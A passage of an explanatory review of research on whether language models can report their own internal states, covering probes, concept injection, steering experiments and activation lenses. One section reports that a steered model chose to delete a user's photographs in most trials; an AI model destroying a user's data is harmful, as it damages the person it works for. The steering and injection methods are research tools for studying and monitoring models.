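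Subtracting people's ratings makes the difference clearer. On the first four sentences, this leaves +2, −2, +2 and −2 for the probe. It leaves +1, −1, +1 and −1 for Model A's answers, which always have the same sign as the probe's values. For Model B's answers it leaves +1, +1, −1 and −1, which are uncorrelated with the probe's values.

If a model's description of a sentence's effect depends on an internal judgement, the description should match the probe's reading of that judgement even where the reading is wrong about people. Cases where the judgement matches human opinion don't show whether the description depends on it, because a model that only repeats human opinion would give the same description.

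Shared mistakes can still have another cause. The probe and Model A both underrate "Your talk was fine", perhaps because "fine" is a pleasant word and each responds to it separately. If Model A's answers had not matched the probe's, the probe might have been picking up something the model doesn't use.

### What the text alone can predict

To account for shared cues, researchers can check how well a predictor that sees only the text predicts the same scores. Singh and colleagues did this for an earlier experiment that seemed to show a model reporting on its own activations. In that experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read sentences labelled according to where each sentence's activation lay along a chosen direction. It then predicted the labels of new sentences with accuracy well above chance.

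However, one of these directions came from a probe for ethical violations, trained on sentences such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried". The model could have predicted the labels by judging the behaviour in each sentence, without access to its own activations. Singh and colleagues therefore trained a probe on shuffled ethical labels, which produced an arbitrary direction along which every sentence still had a definite position. If the model could report positions along a direction, it should have learned to do so for this one too, but its accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

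Other labels came from the direction along which the activations varied most. For these, a classifier using only the model's input embeddings, the lists of numbers that enter the first layer, did at least as well as the model.

A report about a sentence's effect faces the same difficulty. Every answer a model gives depends on its activations in some way, but Singh and colleagues note that nobody treats ordinary sentiment analysis as introspection. Their stricter standard requires the model to represent its own state as a state, not just use it. An answer could depend on a stored judgement about Priya without meeting that standard.

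### Asking about words and measuring their probabilities

Researchers can check a model's reports against its internal judgements more directly for grammar and word prediction than for hurt feelings, because they don't need a probe. They can compare the reports with the probabilities the model assigns to words or sentences.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared the probabilities models assign to the next word with the answers they give when asked about it. After "The keys to the cabinet", researchers can measure whether a model gives "are" or "is" the higher probability. They can also quote the words to the model and ask which word is most likely to come next. A model that perfectly reported its own predictions would give the same probabilities both ways.

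They tested three Flan-T5 models and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models on four tasks:

- predicting the last word of 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items
- choosing the more plausible ending in 395 pairs, such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview"
- judging single sentences from 735 pairs in which only one sentence was grammatical
- choosing the better sentence when both members of those pairs appeared together

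For each task, Hu and Levy measured the model's probabilities directly and also questioned it in three styles. Direct measurement nearly always gave the best results. The two methods agreed less as the task became less like predicting the next word, and as more text separated the sentence from the answer. Asking "How will Priya take this?" is much further from next-word prediction than any of these tasks.

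Asking wasn't always worse than comparing probabilities. In a preliminary test in Mandarin, GPT-3.5 chose the grammatical sentence about 80% of the time when asked, while its probabilities favoured that sentence only 60% of the time. The main lesson is that a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. Hu and Levy compare this with linguists' distinction between what people know about their language and how they perform on a given occasion. It also resembles the gap between encoding information and acting on it in Kwon's chat models.

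### Does a model know its own preferences better than another model's?

A model's answers can be inaccurate and still depend on its own preferences. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested for this dependence by comparing each model's answers with its own probabilities and with those of other models. The study used 21 open models from four families, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Some differed only in the random seed used to start training.

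For two sentences S₁ and S₂, a model's direct preference is

Δ_direct = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

A model's stated preference, Δ_meta, is the corresponding difference between the probabilities of answering "1" and "2" when asked to choose between the sentences, averaged over both orders. The researchers also used prompts about one sentence at a time. They correlated each model's stated preferences with every model's direct preferences, including its own. If a model has special access to its own preferences, its answers should match those preferences better than they match the preferences of a nearly identical model.

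The first experiment used 1,048 pairs of sentences, with only one grammatical sentence in each pair. Models did well by both methods, but the methods often disagreed about particular pairs (Cohen's κ was only about 0.25). To test for special access, Song and colleagues excluded pairs so easy that nearly every model gave the same answer, which left 294. The correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model.

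A model's answers matched its own preferences no better than they matched those of nearly identical models. The correlation with the preferences of models from unrelated families was only 0.03 lower. After the researchers accounted for how similar the models' preferences were, answers matched unrelated models' preferences slightly better than expected, which is the opposite of what special access to a model's own preferences would produce.

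The comparison with near-twins could easily miss special access. Suppose a model's answers correlate with its own preferences at 0.25, and with its twin's preferences only because the two models' preferences are alike. If those preferences correlate at 0.95, the answers should correlate with the twin's preferences at 0.25 × 0.95 ≈ 0.24. A difference of 0.01 would be hard to detect. The comparison with less similar models is more informative because special access would produce a larger difference there.

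In a second experiment, Song and colleagues asked models to choose between two possible next words, using four collections of 1,000 items each. Two of the collections contained nonsense or random words, so a model couldn't match its own probabilities just by knowing the right answer. The result was the same. They acknowledge that larger or closed models might behave differently.

*Looking Inward* (2024) had reached a more positive conclusion. It trained models to predict features of their own replies to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character. They predicted these features better than other models trained on the same facts about those replies. But they had no such advantage in predicting whether hints or follow-up questions would sway their answers, and they failed on some features of longer replies. Song and colleagues point out that this study used special training and didn't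 control for similarity between models in the way theirs did.

Even a clear advantage wouldn't show that a model had stored a judgement. *Looking Inward* suggests that a model may briefly simulate its own reply when asked to predict it. Similarly, a chatbot could evaluate the email to Priya again when the manager asks about it. Its fresh analysis would have the same quirks as its first reading, so the answer would match its own probe better than another model's. Telling fresh analysis from a stored judgement requires evidence about when the judgement formed.

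### When the question changes the state

*Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (Martorell, 2026) examined this timing in models' ratings of their own emotional states. In the paper's first version, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct held 40 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. After each turn, Martorell added a question such as "could you rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9?" to the end of a separate copy of the conversation.

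The model's most likely answer was nearly always one of a few digits, so Martorell used the average of all ten digits, weighted by their probabilities, as the rating. If a model gives 4 a probability of 0.1, 5 a probability of 0.6 and 6 a probability of 0.3, the rating is 0.4 + 3.0 + 1.8 = 5.2.

Martorell compared these ratings with scores from probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. The probes were applied to the model's previous reply, so the activations came from before the question. The rank correlations between ratings and probe scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76 across the four concepts. Steering the model along a probe's direction also shifted the rating as expected. This looked like evidence that the ratings depended on a state that existed before the question.

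The revised version, *Don't Ask*, is much more cautious. It covers eight models and 100 conversations per model, giving 32,000 ratings. It takes probe scores both over the reply before the question and at the token where the model begins its answer. Asking the question shifted the probe scores, and the ratings mostly followed the shifted scores. Even with those scores, the correlation was 0.44 for wellbeing, 0.39 for interest, 0.12 for focus and 0.10 for impulsivity.

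The revised analysis adjusts for turn number, which may explain part of the difference between the versions. If ratings and probe scores both rise over ten turns, they will correlate even if neither depends on the other. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the first version also found a relationship at the first turn.

The ratings also weren't specific to the state being rated. In six of seven Llama and Gemma models, a rating was on average less strongly associated with the probe for the state it rated than with the best-matching of the other three probes. Picking the best of three gives the other probes some advantage by chance, but a rating that measured one state should usually still match its own probe best. The models' ratings of their own states were associated with their ratings of the user (0.27 to 0.38) almost as strongly as with their ratings of "the assistant" (0.31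 to 0.44). In larger models, the ratings of self and user were more distinct, but the ratings were no more specific to their own probes.

Steering still changed the ratings in the revised study, so they depend on something inside the model. But Martorell acknowledges that the activation at the start of an answer may already contain the number the model is about to write. Fresh analysis would therefore also produce a match between that activation and the rating. The model could have used attention to retrieve its earlier state, but the study found no strong evidence that it did.

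The same concern applies to Anthropic's comparison of self-ratings with emotion probes in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to *Don't Ask*, Anthropic read the probes only after the question and found at most moderate correlations for ratings of sentiment.

These experiments concern the emotions a model expresses in its own replies, and each used one wording of the question and a scale from 0 to 9, so they don't show how a model would answer a question about Priya. But they do show that a probe applied after such a question may measure a state that the question created.

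### A judgement that forms before the question

Models' confidence in their answers seems to work differently. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studies models that answer a question and then rate their confidence. The evidence suggests that a model forms a representation of its confidence while answering, before anything indicates that a rating will follow, and later retrieves it to give the rating.

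That representation also explains a good deal of variation in the ratings that the answer's token probabilities don't explain. It appears at a different position from where the model generates the answer. The researchers therefore think it reflects how well the answer fits the question, not just how fluently the model produced it. They describe retrieval as the main route but allow that others contribute.

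A stored judgement about Priya should produce this pattern. Pythia is a partial precedent, since it stores a clause's sentiment at a comma and uses it later. But a model may have more use for confidence when it answers than for Priya's feelings when it reads an email, so evidence about one doesn't settle whether the model stores the other.

### Do a model's stated criteria match its scores?

Researchers can also check a model's explanations against its behaviour, without examining its activations. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) tested whether the qualities a model praises in literature affect the scores it gives. Most of the results come from DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

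Moëll had the model evaluate 30 texts, from the opening of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* to anonymous forum posts. Its reasoning about the better texts emphasised deliberate craft, depth and a distinctive voice, and often cited precise vocabulary as a strength. Moëll then rewrote five famous passages to weaken one quality at a time and had the model score them again. The table shows how far the scores fell on a scale of 1 to 10, averaged over five runs.

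| What Moëll weakened | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.41 |
| Imagery | 0.56 |
| Rhythm | 1.99 |
| Voice | 2.34 |
| Sentence structure | 2.78 |
| All of these | 5.64 |

Simplifying the vocabulary lowered the score the least, even though the model had often praised word choice. In a single run with another model, Qwen's QwQ, the drop was almost the same, at 0.40. The importance of voice varied by author. Making the voice generic lowered Virginia Woolf's score by 5.7 points and George Orwell's by 0.4. The model's general praise of voice barely reflected this difference.

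One would expect this mismatch if the model were repeating common opinion, since critics often praise great writers' choice of words. The mismatch is also striking because the model gives its reasoning before the score, so the reasoning could have influenced the score.

However, the changes differed in size. In the sample from *Beloved*, the vocabulary version turns "spiteful" into "mean" and "venom" into "anger" but keeps most of the wording, while the voice version rewrites nearly everything. The vocabulary score may have fallen less because less had changed. Researchers could check this by asking people how much worse each version is, but Moëll had no human ratings.

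The model's familiarity with the passages is another problem. When it evaluated the original texts, it named the author or work in 6 of 30 cases, including the passages by Morrison, Woolf and Gabriel García Márquez that Moëll later rewrote. If it still recognised *Beloved* after a few substitutions, it might have kept the score high because of the book's reputation. Recognition can't fully explain the scores, because heavier rewriting lowered them sharply.

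The experiment compares the model's scores with its stated reasons, both of which the model writes. It provides some evidence that the stated reasons leave out some of what affects the scores, but it can't show whether the model had judged a passage before it began to reason.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare a probe for reader response with the same model's verbal analysis of the same sentences. Among the closest, *Beyond Generative Decoding* (2026) compares sentiment scores read from a model's activations with the scores the model writes, but sentiment isn't a reader's reaction. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) uses labels that record which of two replies a person preferred. A linear probe, which reads the model's internal states without asking it anything, identified the preferred reply in about 61% of new pairs,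 compared with 50% for guessing.

Jaipersaud and colleagues present probes as a more efficient alternative to prompting for analysing persuasion in many conversations. But they compared their Llama probes with GPT-4's verbal judgements, so the comparison provides little evidence of what Llama itself would report.

The missing study would start with messages whose recipients had said how they felt. Researchers would train a probe on some of the messages and apply it to the rest before asking the model anything. They would then ask the model to rate each remaining message's effect, and fit

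answer = a + b₁(people) + b₂(text-only classifier) + b₃(probe)

A positive b₃ would mean that the model's answers still track the probe's output after accounting for human opinion and simple cues in the text. In the invented example, which has no text-only classifier, Model A has b₁ = 0.5 and b₃ = 0.5, and Model B has b₁ = 1 and b₃ = 0.

b₃ could still be positive if the model analysed the message afresh when questioned, with the same quirks as in its first reading. The researchers would therefore change the model's activations along the probe's direction at the message's tokens, before the question, and see whether the answer changes. Concept injection uses a similar intervention to test models' reports about themselves. If the altered model now expected Priya to be pleased, but still described the manager's annoyance and the meaning of "finally" as before, its answer would depend on a judgement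 about Priya that it had formed while reading.

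## Can models detect and name their own internal states at all?

Several studies have added a known concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it notices anything. Because the researchers know what they added, they can check the answer. No published study appears to have run the harder test of altering a model's judgement of a reader's reaction to see whether the model's description of it changes.

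### Four criteria for introspection

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) counts a model's description of its own state as introspective only if the description meets four criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | A model claims to know a fact that it doesn't know |
| Grounding | The description would change if the state changed | A model correctly calls itself a transformer, but only because training taught it to say so |
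| Internality | The state affects the description directly, not through text the model has already written | A model rereads its own strange replies and concludes that a user has tricked it into breaking its rules |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers that it is in the state before describing it | Researchers stimulate neurons that make a model say "love", and it completes "I am thinking about" with "love" |

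The fourth criterion is the hardest to test, and Lindsey doesn't claim to have shown directly that a model meets it. The indirect test is to ask the model whether it notices an unexpected thought. A tendency to say "love" can lead a model to end a sentence with that word, but it doesn't by itself lead the model to answer "yes" to this question. A model that answers "yes" only when researchers have added a thought must therefore have taken at least one further processing step.

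### Concept injection step by step

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested nine Claude models. The procedure for a concept such as "dust" has five steps:

1. Ask the model "Tell me about dust" and record the activation just before its reply.
2. Do the same for many other words and subtract their average activation. The difference, v, is the direction for "dust".
3. In a new conversation, explain that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model and will do so on some trials. Ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
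4. While the model reads the question and replies, steer it along v at a chosen layer and strength.
5. Repeat the question without adding anything, to count false alarms.

Another Claude model graded the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before mentioning the concept. The last condition is meant to ensure internality, since a model that has already written about dust could infer the injected concept from its own text.

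Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Anthropic's released versions of Claude gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey chose the layer and strength after comparing many, so the 20% is somewhat inflated, but a model that was guessing would almost never name the right concept.

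Opus 4.1 detected injected concepts most often when they were injected at one layer about two thirds of the way through the model. With injections at later layers, it sometimes reported the concept only after it had begun to talk about it. In one reply, it denied detecting anything, described its state as its "typical amphitheaters", and then reported a thought about amphitheaters. Weak injections usually went unreported, while strong ones dominated the reply. After a strong injection of "vegetables", for example, the model wrote that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Sometimes the model denied an injection in words that showed its influence, such as a remark that the ocean remained calm.

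An injection could also have raised the score just by making the model more likely to say "yes". Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no", and the share of "yes" answers didn't rise. The model might also have claimed to detect a thought because doing so let it talk about an injected concept such as dust. When a new prompt let it talk about any concept even if it detected nothing, it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

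The ability depended heavily on training and on how the question was worded. Base models often gave false alarms, and none named the right concept more often than it gave a false alarm. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injection, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept. The details that models add may also be invented. A reply may describe "dust" as feeling artificially prominent, but the experiment checks only whether the model detected something and named it correctly.

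In another experiment, Lindsey didn't tell Claude about injected thoughts. Claude read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind, but Lindsey forced the answer to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had added the "bread" direction to the activations on the original sentence, Claude was more likely to say it had meant the word. Adding the direction after the forced answer had no such effect.

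Claude's answer therefore depended on activations from before the word appeared. That isn't quite evidence that Claude consulted a stored intention, because the added direction also makes "bread" a more likely response to the sentence, so a model that worked out from scratch what it would have said might accept the word too. The effect was strongest slightly past the middle of the model, and adding the direction at the layer that was best for detecting thoughts had no effect. Lindsey concludes that models use different mechanisms in the two tasks.

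### What is a correct "yes" responding to?

Singh and colleagues accept that injections affect what models report, but question what a model is detecting when it correctly answers "yes". Lindsey's design includes only trials with an injection and trials with no intervention, so "a researcher altered my activations" and "something here is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. A model that detected only general irregularity would do as well as one that monitored its own activations.

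A system can detect an irregularity without representing itself. Suppose a program prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation's length exceeds some threshold. Its reports could be accurate and would depend on the activation through an internal process, but nothing in the program would represent the activation as one of its own states. Singh and colleagues argue that a model's reports could work this way, and that accuracy alone can't rule it out.

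To separate the two explanations, they added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. The prompt began with instructions such as "You are obsessed with sushi" and "Everything is about sushi", and they left the activations unchanged. A model that detects changes to its activations should respond to these trials as it does to untouched ones. The table shows how often three models claimed an injection when their only options were an injection or nothing.

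| Model | Nothing done | Concept injected | Prompt pushes the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 36% | 33% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 11% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 4% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often after the pushy prompt as after a real injection. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B came closest to Claude's pattern of few false alarms and some correct detections, but they also often reported an injection after the pushy prompt alone.

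That may have happened because the models had no better answer to choose, so the researchers also added the prompt as a possible cause. With one wording of the question, Llama-3.1-70B answered as follows.

| What happened | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Concept injected | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Prompt pushed the concept | 55% | 17% | 28% |

In 78% of trials with an injection and 34% of trials without one, the model reported that something had happened. But it named the prompt as the cause almost as often as the injection, which is consistent with a general sensitivity to irregularity.

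The test has its own weaknesses. When the prompt pushed the concept, the right answer was visible in the text, yet Llama still reported nothing in 55% of trials. Some of its errors may come from misunderstanding the task rather than from a lack of access to its own states. Singh and colleagues also couldn't test the Claude models Lindsey studied, because their activations aren't available outside Anthropic. In the models they did test, injections were easiest to detect between layers 2 and 8, far earlier than in Opus 4.1, so the mechanism may be different.

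They were also suspicious of a test of beliefs by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, who had asked models to predict how strongly their activations favoured a known fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, over a false claim in the prompt that it was Rome. Gemma-3-27B predicted the correct level, out of three, 48% of the time for the fact and 42% for the false claim. A linear probe given only the input embeddings of "France" and "Rome" was correct 57% and 50% of the time. The model may have relied on something as simple as how common the names are.

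Singh and colleagues leave open the possibility that models can introspect. They concede that a model could pass their three-way test without representing its own states. Better evidence would be an internal signal that responds to many kinds of abnormal processing and that the model also uses for other purposes, such as setting its confidence.

### The components that decide whether and where

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a task designed with these objections in mind. The model sees ten labelled words. The researchers either add a concept's direction to the activation at one of them or do nothing, and the model must answer with the label of the altered word or "none". The text is the same in both cases, and only the first token of the answer counts, so the model can't learn anything from its own output.

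Gemma-3-12B named the right position in 66% of injected trials, Qwen3-4B in 54% and Llama-3.1-8B in 44%. Guessing among the positions would give 10%. False alarm rates averaged 12%, 11% and 37%, respectively. The models were tested under favourable conditions. The researchers searched each model's vocabulary and kept the 300 concepts that the model had located best in earlier trials. They also added vectors three to six times as long as the activation they were added to, far outside the range of ordinary text.

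The size of the change alone doesn't explain the models' reports. When Zou and colleagues added random vectors of the same length, the models named the right position in 0% to 7% of trials and claimed a change about as often as when nothing had been added. A program that only compared an activation's length with a threshold would have responded to both kinds of vector.

They then looked for the attention heads that produce the answer, by running the model with and without an injection and swapping the outputs of selected heads between the two runs. They found two groups:

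- Gate heads affect whether the model reports a change. There are 32 of them in the middle layers of each model, or 3% to 4% of all its heads. Restoring their normal outputs during an injected run made the model answer "none" much more often.
- Router heads, of which each model has only one or two in a later layer, affect which position it names. Redirecting their attention to a different word often changed the answer to that word's label.

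In one test, the gate heads' outputs came from an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs came from an injection at another. The models named the position of the router heads' injection in 38% to 40% of trials and that of the gate heads' injection in 3% to 5%.

The gate heads also help explain why models detect some concepts more easily than others. An attention head scores each earlier token by taking the inner product of its query, q, with that token's key, k. If an injection changes the key by Δk, the score changes in proportion to Δk·q. A large change at right angles to the query therefore has no effect on the score and can go unreported, while a smaller one in line with the query can have a strong effect. For the concepts that models located well, the main change in the keys was 8% to 22% larger than for the others, but the query responded to it 20% to 80% more strongly.

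Zou and colleagues think that detecting an internal anomaly can be the first stage of introspection rather than an alternative to it, provided that the report meets Lindsey's criteria. They point out that the router heads' information doesn't fully restore the report when the gate heads have their normal outputs. The injection therefore isn't translated directly into a position label, which they take as indirect support for the fourth criterion.

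This answers the simplest version of the critique but not the deeper one. A burglar alarm may have one circuit that sets off the bell and another that shows which window is open, yet neither represents the alarm's own state. The random directions rule out a detector that responds only to size, but not one that responds to anything resembling a word out of place. Zou and colleagues also replaced one of the ten words with the concept's name, and the models rarely picked it out. But a new word is hardly out of place in a list of unrelated words, so this doesn't repeat the test with the pushy prompt.

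### States that models don't report

Other experiments have found that models have almost no ability to report internal changes. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activations of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Across 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, the models' reports distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.5007, where guessing would score 0.5.

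For comparison, suppose a model says "yes" in 20% of injected trials and never in untouched ones. If we pair a random injected trial with a random untouched one, the injected trial has the stronger report 20% of the time, and the two tie the other 80%. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 0.6. Opus 4.1 did at least that well at its best setting, so its ability was modest but clearly different from what Ferrara found.

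The open models' activations did contain information about the change. Linear probes detected it with 75% and 96% accuracy in the two models for which Ferrara had calibrated its strength. A model trained to report such changes correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones, even though the changes used directions that weren't in its training. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but it stated lower confidence when something had changed, and that confidence alone distinguished altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647.

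*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) used a similar design for a state that affects behaviour. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found a direction that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant states. Ferrara added this direction to the activations of Llama and Qwen models while they did a neutral task, then asked them in a new turn whether anything had changed and, if so, what. One control reused the same conversation without adding the direction, so the model could respond only to its own altered words.

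Qwen2.5-32B never named the pain in 2,880 trials. The three smaller setups, built from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, were each tested with three wordings and four strengths. In 35 of these 36 combinations, the model never named pain. In the other, Llama named it in 4 of 120 trials, compared with 3 of 120 when it was given only its text. In one condition, Llama detected slightly more than its text revealed, reporting some change in an extra 6.7% of trials.

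The models might have said nothing because the pain direction was no longer active while they answered, so Ferrara also kept it active during the question and the reply. At about the strength used in the original research, models then named pain in at most 1.9% of trials. At higher strengths they named it more often, but they also found pain in neutral passages by someone else. The rate for their own state exceeded the rate for those passages by at most 2.2 percentage points. For sadness and fear, the difference was 2 to 30 points in 6 of 20 conditions, so the failure was more complete for pain than for emotions in general.

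The unreported state still had large effects. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain direction and in 16% to 29% with the sadness direction. A probe at the point where the report begins distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. Smaller models with extra training could report the state perfectly on new tasks.

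"Pain" may not be the right name for the state. When Ferrara had models complete sentences ending in "I feel:", the pain direction produced words such as "guilty", "ashamed" and "worthless", and never a word for physical pain. When asked to name the state, the models had to choose from pain, sadness, fear, a change without emotion, or nothing, so a model that detected something like guilt had no accurate option. That could explain why they didn't choose "pain", but not why they nearly always chose "nothing".

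### Why one model gets such different results

Llama-3.1-8B appears in three of these studies, which makes it possible to compare the methods.

| Study | What the researchers added | What the model reported |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | A concept, at layer 2 | An injection in 36% of injected trials and 20% of untouched ones |
| Zou and colleagues | A concept chosen because the model locates it well, at the first layer, six times as long as the activation | The right one of ten positions in 44% of trials |
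| Ferrara, on pain | Pain, at layer 16, up to 1.5 times as long as a typical activation | Pain in at most 4 of 120 trials |

Strong injections in early layers produced reports, while weaker ones in middle layers didn't. Ferrara cites work by Hahami and colleagues that also found this model sensitive to injections only in its early layers. The questions differed too, because choosing one of ten positions doesn't require naming the concept. These results therefore don't give a single answer to whether Llama can introspect, and neither the 44% nor the near-zero rate measures its general ability.

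The two studies by Ferrara share an author and a method, so they don't independently confirm each other. Their control conditions are unusually strict, but strict controls are most useful for ruling out shortcuts when a model succeeds. The controls can't explain why these models so rarely reported anything.

### Deciding and reporting with the same components

Nothing is injected in an experiment by Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of 100 invented customers. One was Gregor Samsa, who was choosing a washing machine. Each customer had hidden weights p for five attributes, drawn at random between −100 and 100, and preferred the option with the higher total

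U = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p₅x₅

where each x is the attribute's value rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose only noise and price matter, with weights of −100 and −50. A quiet, expensive machine with values of 0.2 and 0.9 scores −20 − 45 = −65. A loud, cheap one with values of 0.8 and 0.1 scores −80 − 5 = −85, so Samsa takes the quiet one. The model saw only choices like this and never the weights. Because the weights were random, it couldn't guess them from common sense.

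The researchers then asked the model, in a separate conversation, how heavily it had weighted each attribute. They compared its answers with the weights that best explained its choices.

| Training steps | Choices match the hidden weights | Reports match the choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The values are correlations. The model learned to choose well long before it could describe its choices, and it gained that ability without any training on descriptions. Smaller models in the same family also learned to choose well, but their descriptions of their choices stayed inaccurate.

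Atkinson and colleagues suspected that a report becomes accurate when the model uses the same components to decide and to report. To test this, they took the model from each of these two points in training and taught it one new customer at a time through an adapter, a small set of additional weights. This produced 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter that chose about equally well. They estimated how much each part of the adapter contributed to deciding and to reporting, then calculated the cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

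In the models that reported accurately, layer 38 was the most important for both reporting and deciding. In the inaccurate ones, it was layer 38 for reporting but layer 49 for deciding. The preferences may therefore have been stored too late in the network for the reporting components to use them. In a smaller model, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers made the reports more accurate, which supports this explanation.

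The two groups' scores overlapped, so the method can't yet identify an individual model as an accurate reporter. All 32 accurate reporters were built on the later version of the model and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier version, so some of the difference between 0.34 and 0.08 could come from other things that changed during training.

Shared components are good evidence of grounding, but they don't show that the model observes itself deciding. Training might have stored something like "Samsa hates noise", and the model might look this up both when it chooses a machine and when it answers the question. Singh and colleagues raise this possibility about an earlier study that used the same task. Atkinson and colleagues call a report introspective if it is accurate and grounded, which is a lower standard than Lindsey's.

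### From an injected concept to an ordinary judgement

Unlike "Do you detect an injected thought?", the question "How will Priya take this?" is about Priya, not the model. The chatbot could answer it from a stored judgement without registering that it had made one, so its description would have to be grounded in that judgement but wouldn't have to meet Lindsey's fourth criterion.

Ferrara found that the pain direction changed what Qwen did even though Qwen didn't report it. The chatbot's earlier judgement about Priya could also shape its answer, and Ferrara's results don't rule this out. But they show that a model can fail to report a state that a probe detects almost perfectly, so the chatbot could likewise fail to report its judgement about Priya's hurt.

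Lindsey's 20% shows that a model can sometimes report an internal state that hasn't first appeared in the text, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary reading. "Dust" is out of place in a conversation unrelated to dust, whereas reading the email should produce a judgement that Priya will be hurt. If models succeed by noticing irregularity, as Singh and colleagues suspect, that ability wouldn't help them report this judgement. The "bread" experiment is closer to ordinary reading, because Claude's answer depended on activations from earlier in the conversation and the prompt didn't mention injection.

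Zou and colleagues identified gate heads in a task about artificial changes but left open whether these heads contribute to reports in free-form text. One could test this by replacing the heads' outputs with their average values while the model describes Priya's reaction. If the description stayed the same, the gate heads would probably be specific to detecting changes, and we could infer little from the study about descriptions of emails.

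The experiment with Gregor Samsa applies best here, because the model learned its preferences and used them without interference. It shows that a model can make good judgements and still describe them badly, so a chatbot that writes a realistic reply from Priya might still be wrong about why she would write it. However, the preferences were part of the model's weights and applied in every conversation, while a judgement about Priya would exist only in the activations for one email. Researchers could still adapt the method to compare the components that matter when a model writes Priya's reply with those that matter when it describes her reaction.

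Researchers could also add Lindsey's question to the proposed test of Priya's email. They would steer the activations on the email towards "hurt", then ask the model in separate conversations whether it had detected a change and how Priya would feel. If it reported no change but the steering made it predict that Priya would be more upset, its prediction would depend on an internal state that it couldn't report as its own.

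## Can other tools put a model's internal judgement into words?

If a model can't report one of its own states, researchers can try to translate its activations into words. They could examine its activations on the email to Priya before anyone asks the model about it, and might find "reproach" or "she will feel hurt". They wouldn't need to collect labelled emails first, as they would for a linear probe.

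### From an activation to a list of words

The simplest tool, the logit lens, applies the model's last step to an activation from an earlier layer. In that step, the model predicts the next token by scoring each token v in its vocabulary with the inner product h·w_v, where h is the final activation and w_v is a fixed list of numbers for that token. Kuribayashi and colleagues used the logit lens to predict reading times.

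This works poorly in early layers, where a model may encode the same content in other directions. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with a method they call the Jacobian lens. They measure how a small change in an activation at layer ℓ changes the final activations at that token and at later ones, then average over 1,000 texts:

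J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final/∂h_ℓ

Apart from a normalisation step, the score for each token v is then (J_ℓ h)·w_v. In a toy model where h has two numbers, let "rude" have w = (1, 0) and "kind" have w = (0, 1). For h = (1, 3), the logit lens gives "rude" a score of 1 and "kind" a score of 3. But if the later layers usually swap the two numbers, J_ℓ h is (3, 1), and the Jacobian lens ranks "rude" first.

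Another version, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer by predicting the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the final answer and miss the steps in between. Applied to Maya's message, it might show the chatbot's soothing reply instead of any judgement that led to it.

The words that a lens produces also depend on the texts used to fit it. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fitted Jacobian lenses to Ministral-3-8B on English and on Chinese text. At one layer, the two lenses gave different top words for every prompt, although the activations were identical. Refitting a lens on more text in the same language changed the top word for at most 10% of prompts. The same underlying feature often contributed most to both the English and the Chinese lens's top words, for up to 78% of prompts at one layer. A lens printing "rude" instead of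 "offensive" is therefore weak evidence that the model distinguishes between them.

### What a model can put into words

In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, only about 25 of the lens's word directions are clearly active at a typical token. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations formed by adding a few of these directions with positive weights. The J-space part of the activations accounts for at most 10% of their variation. Many of the autoencoder features outside the J-space track grammar and bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

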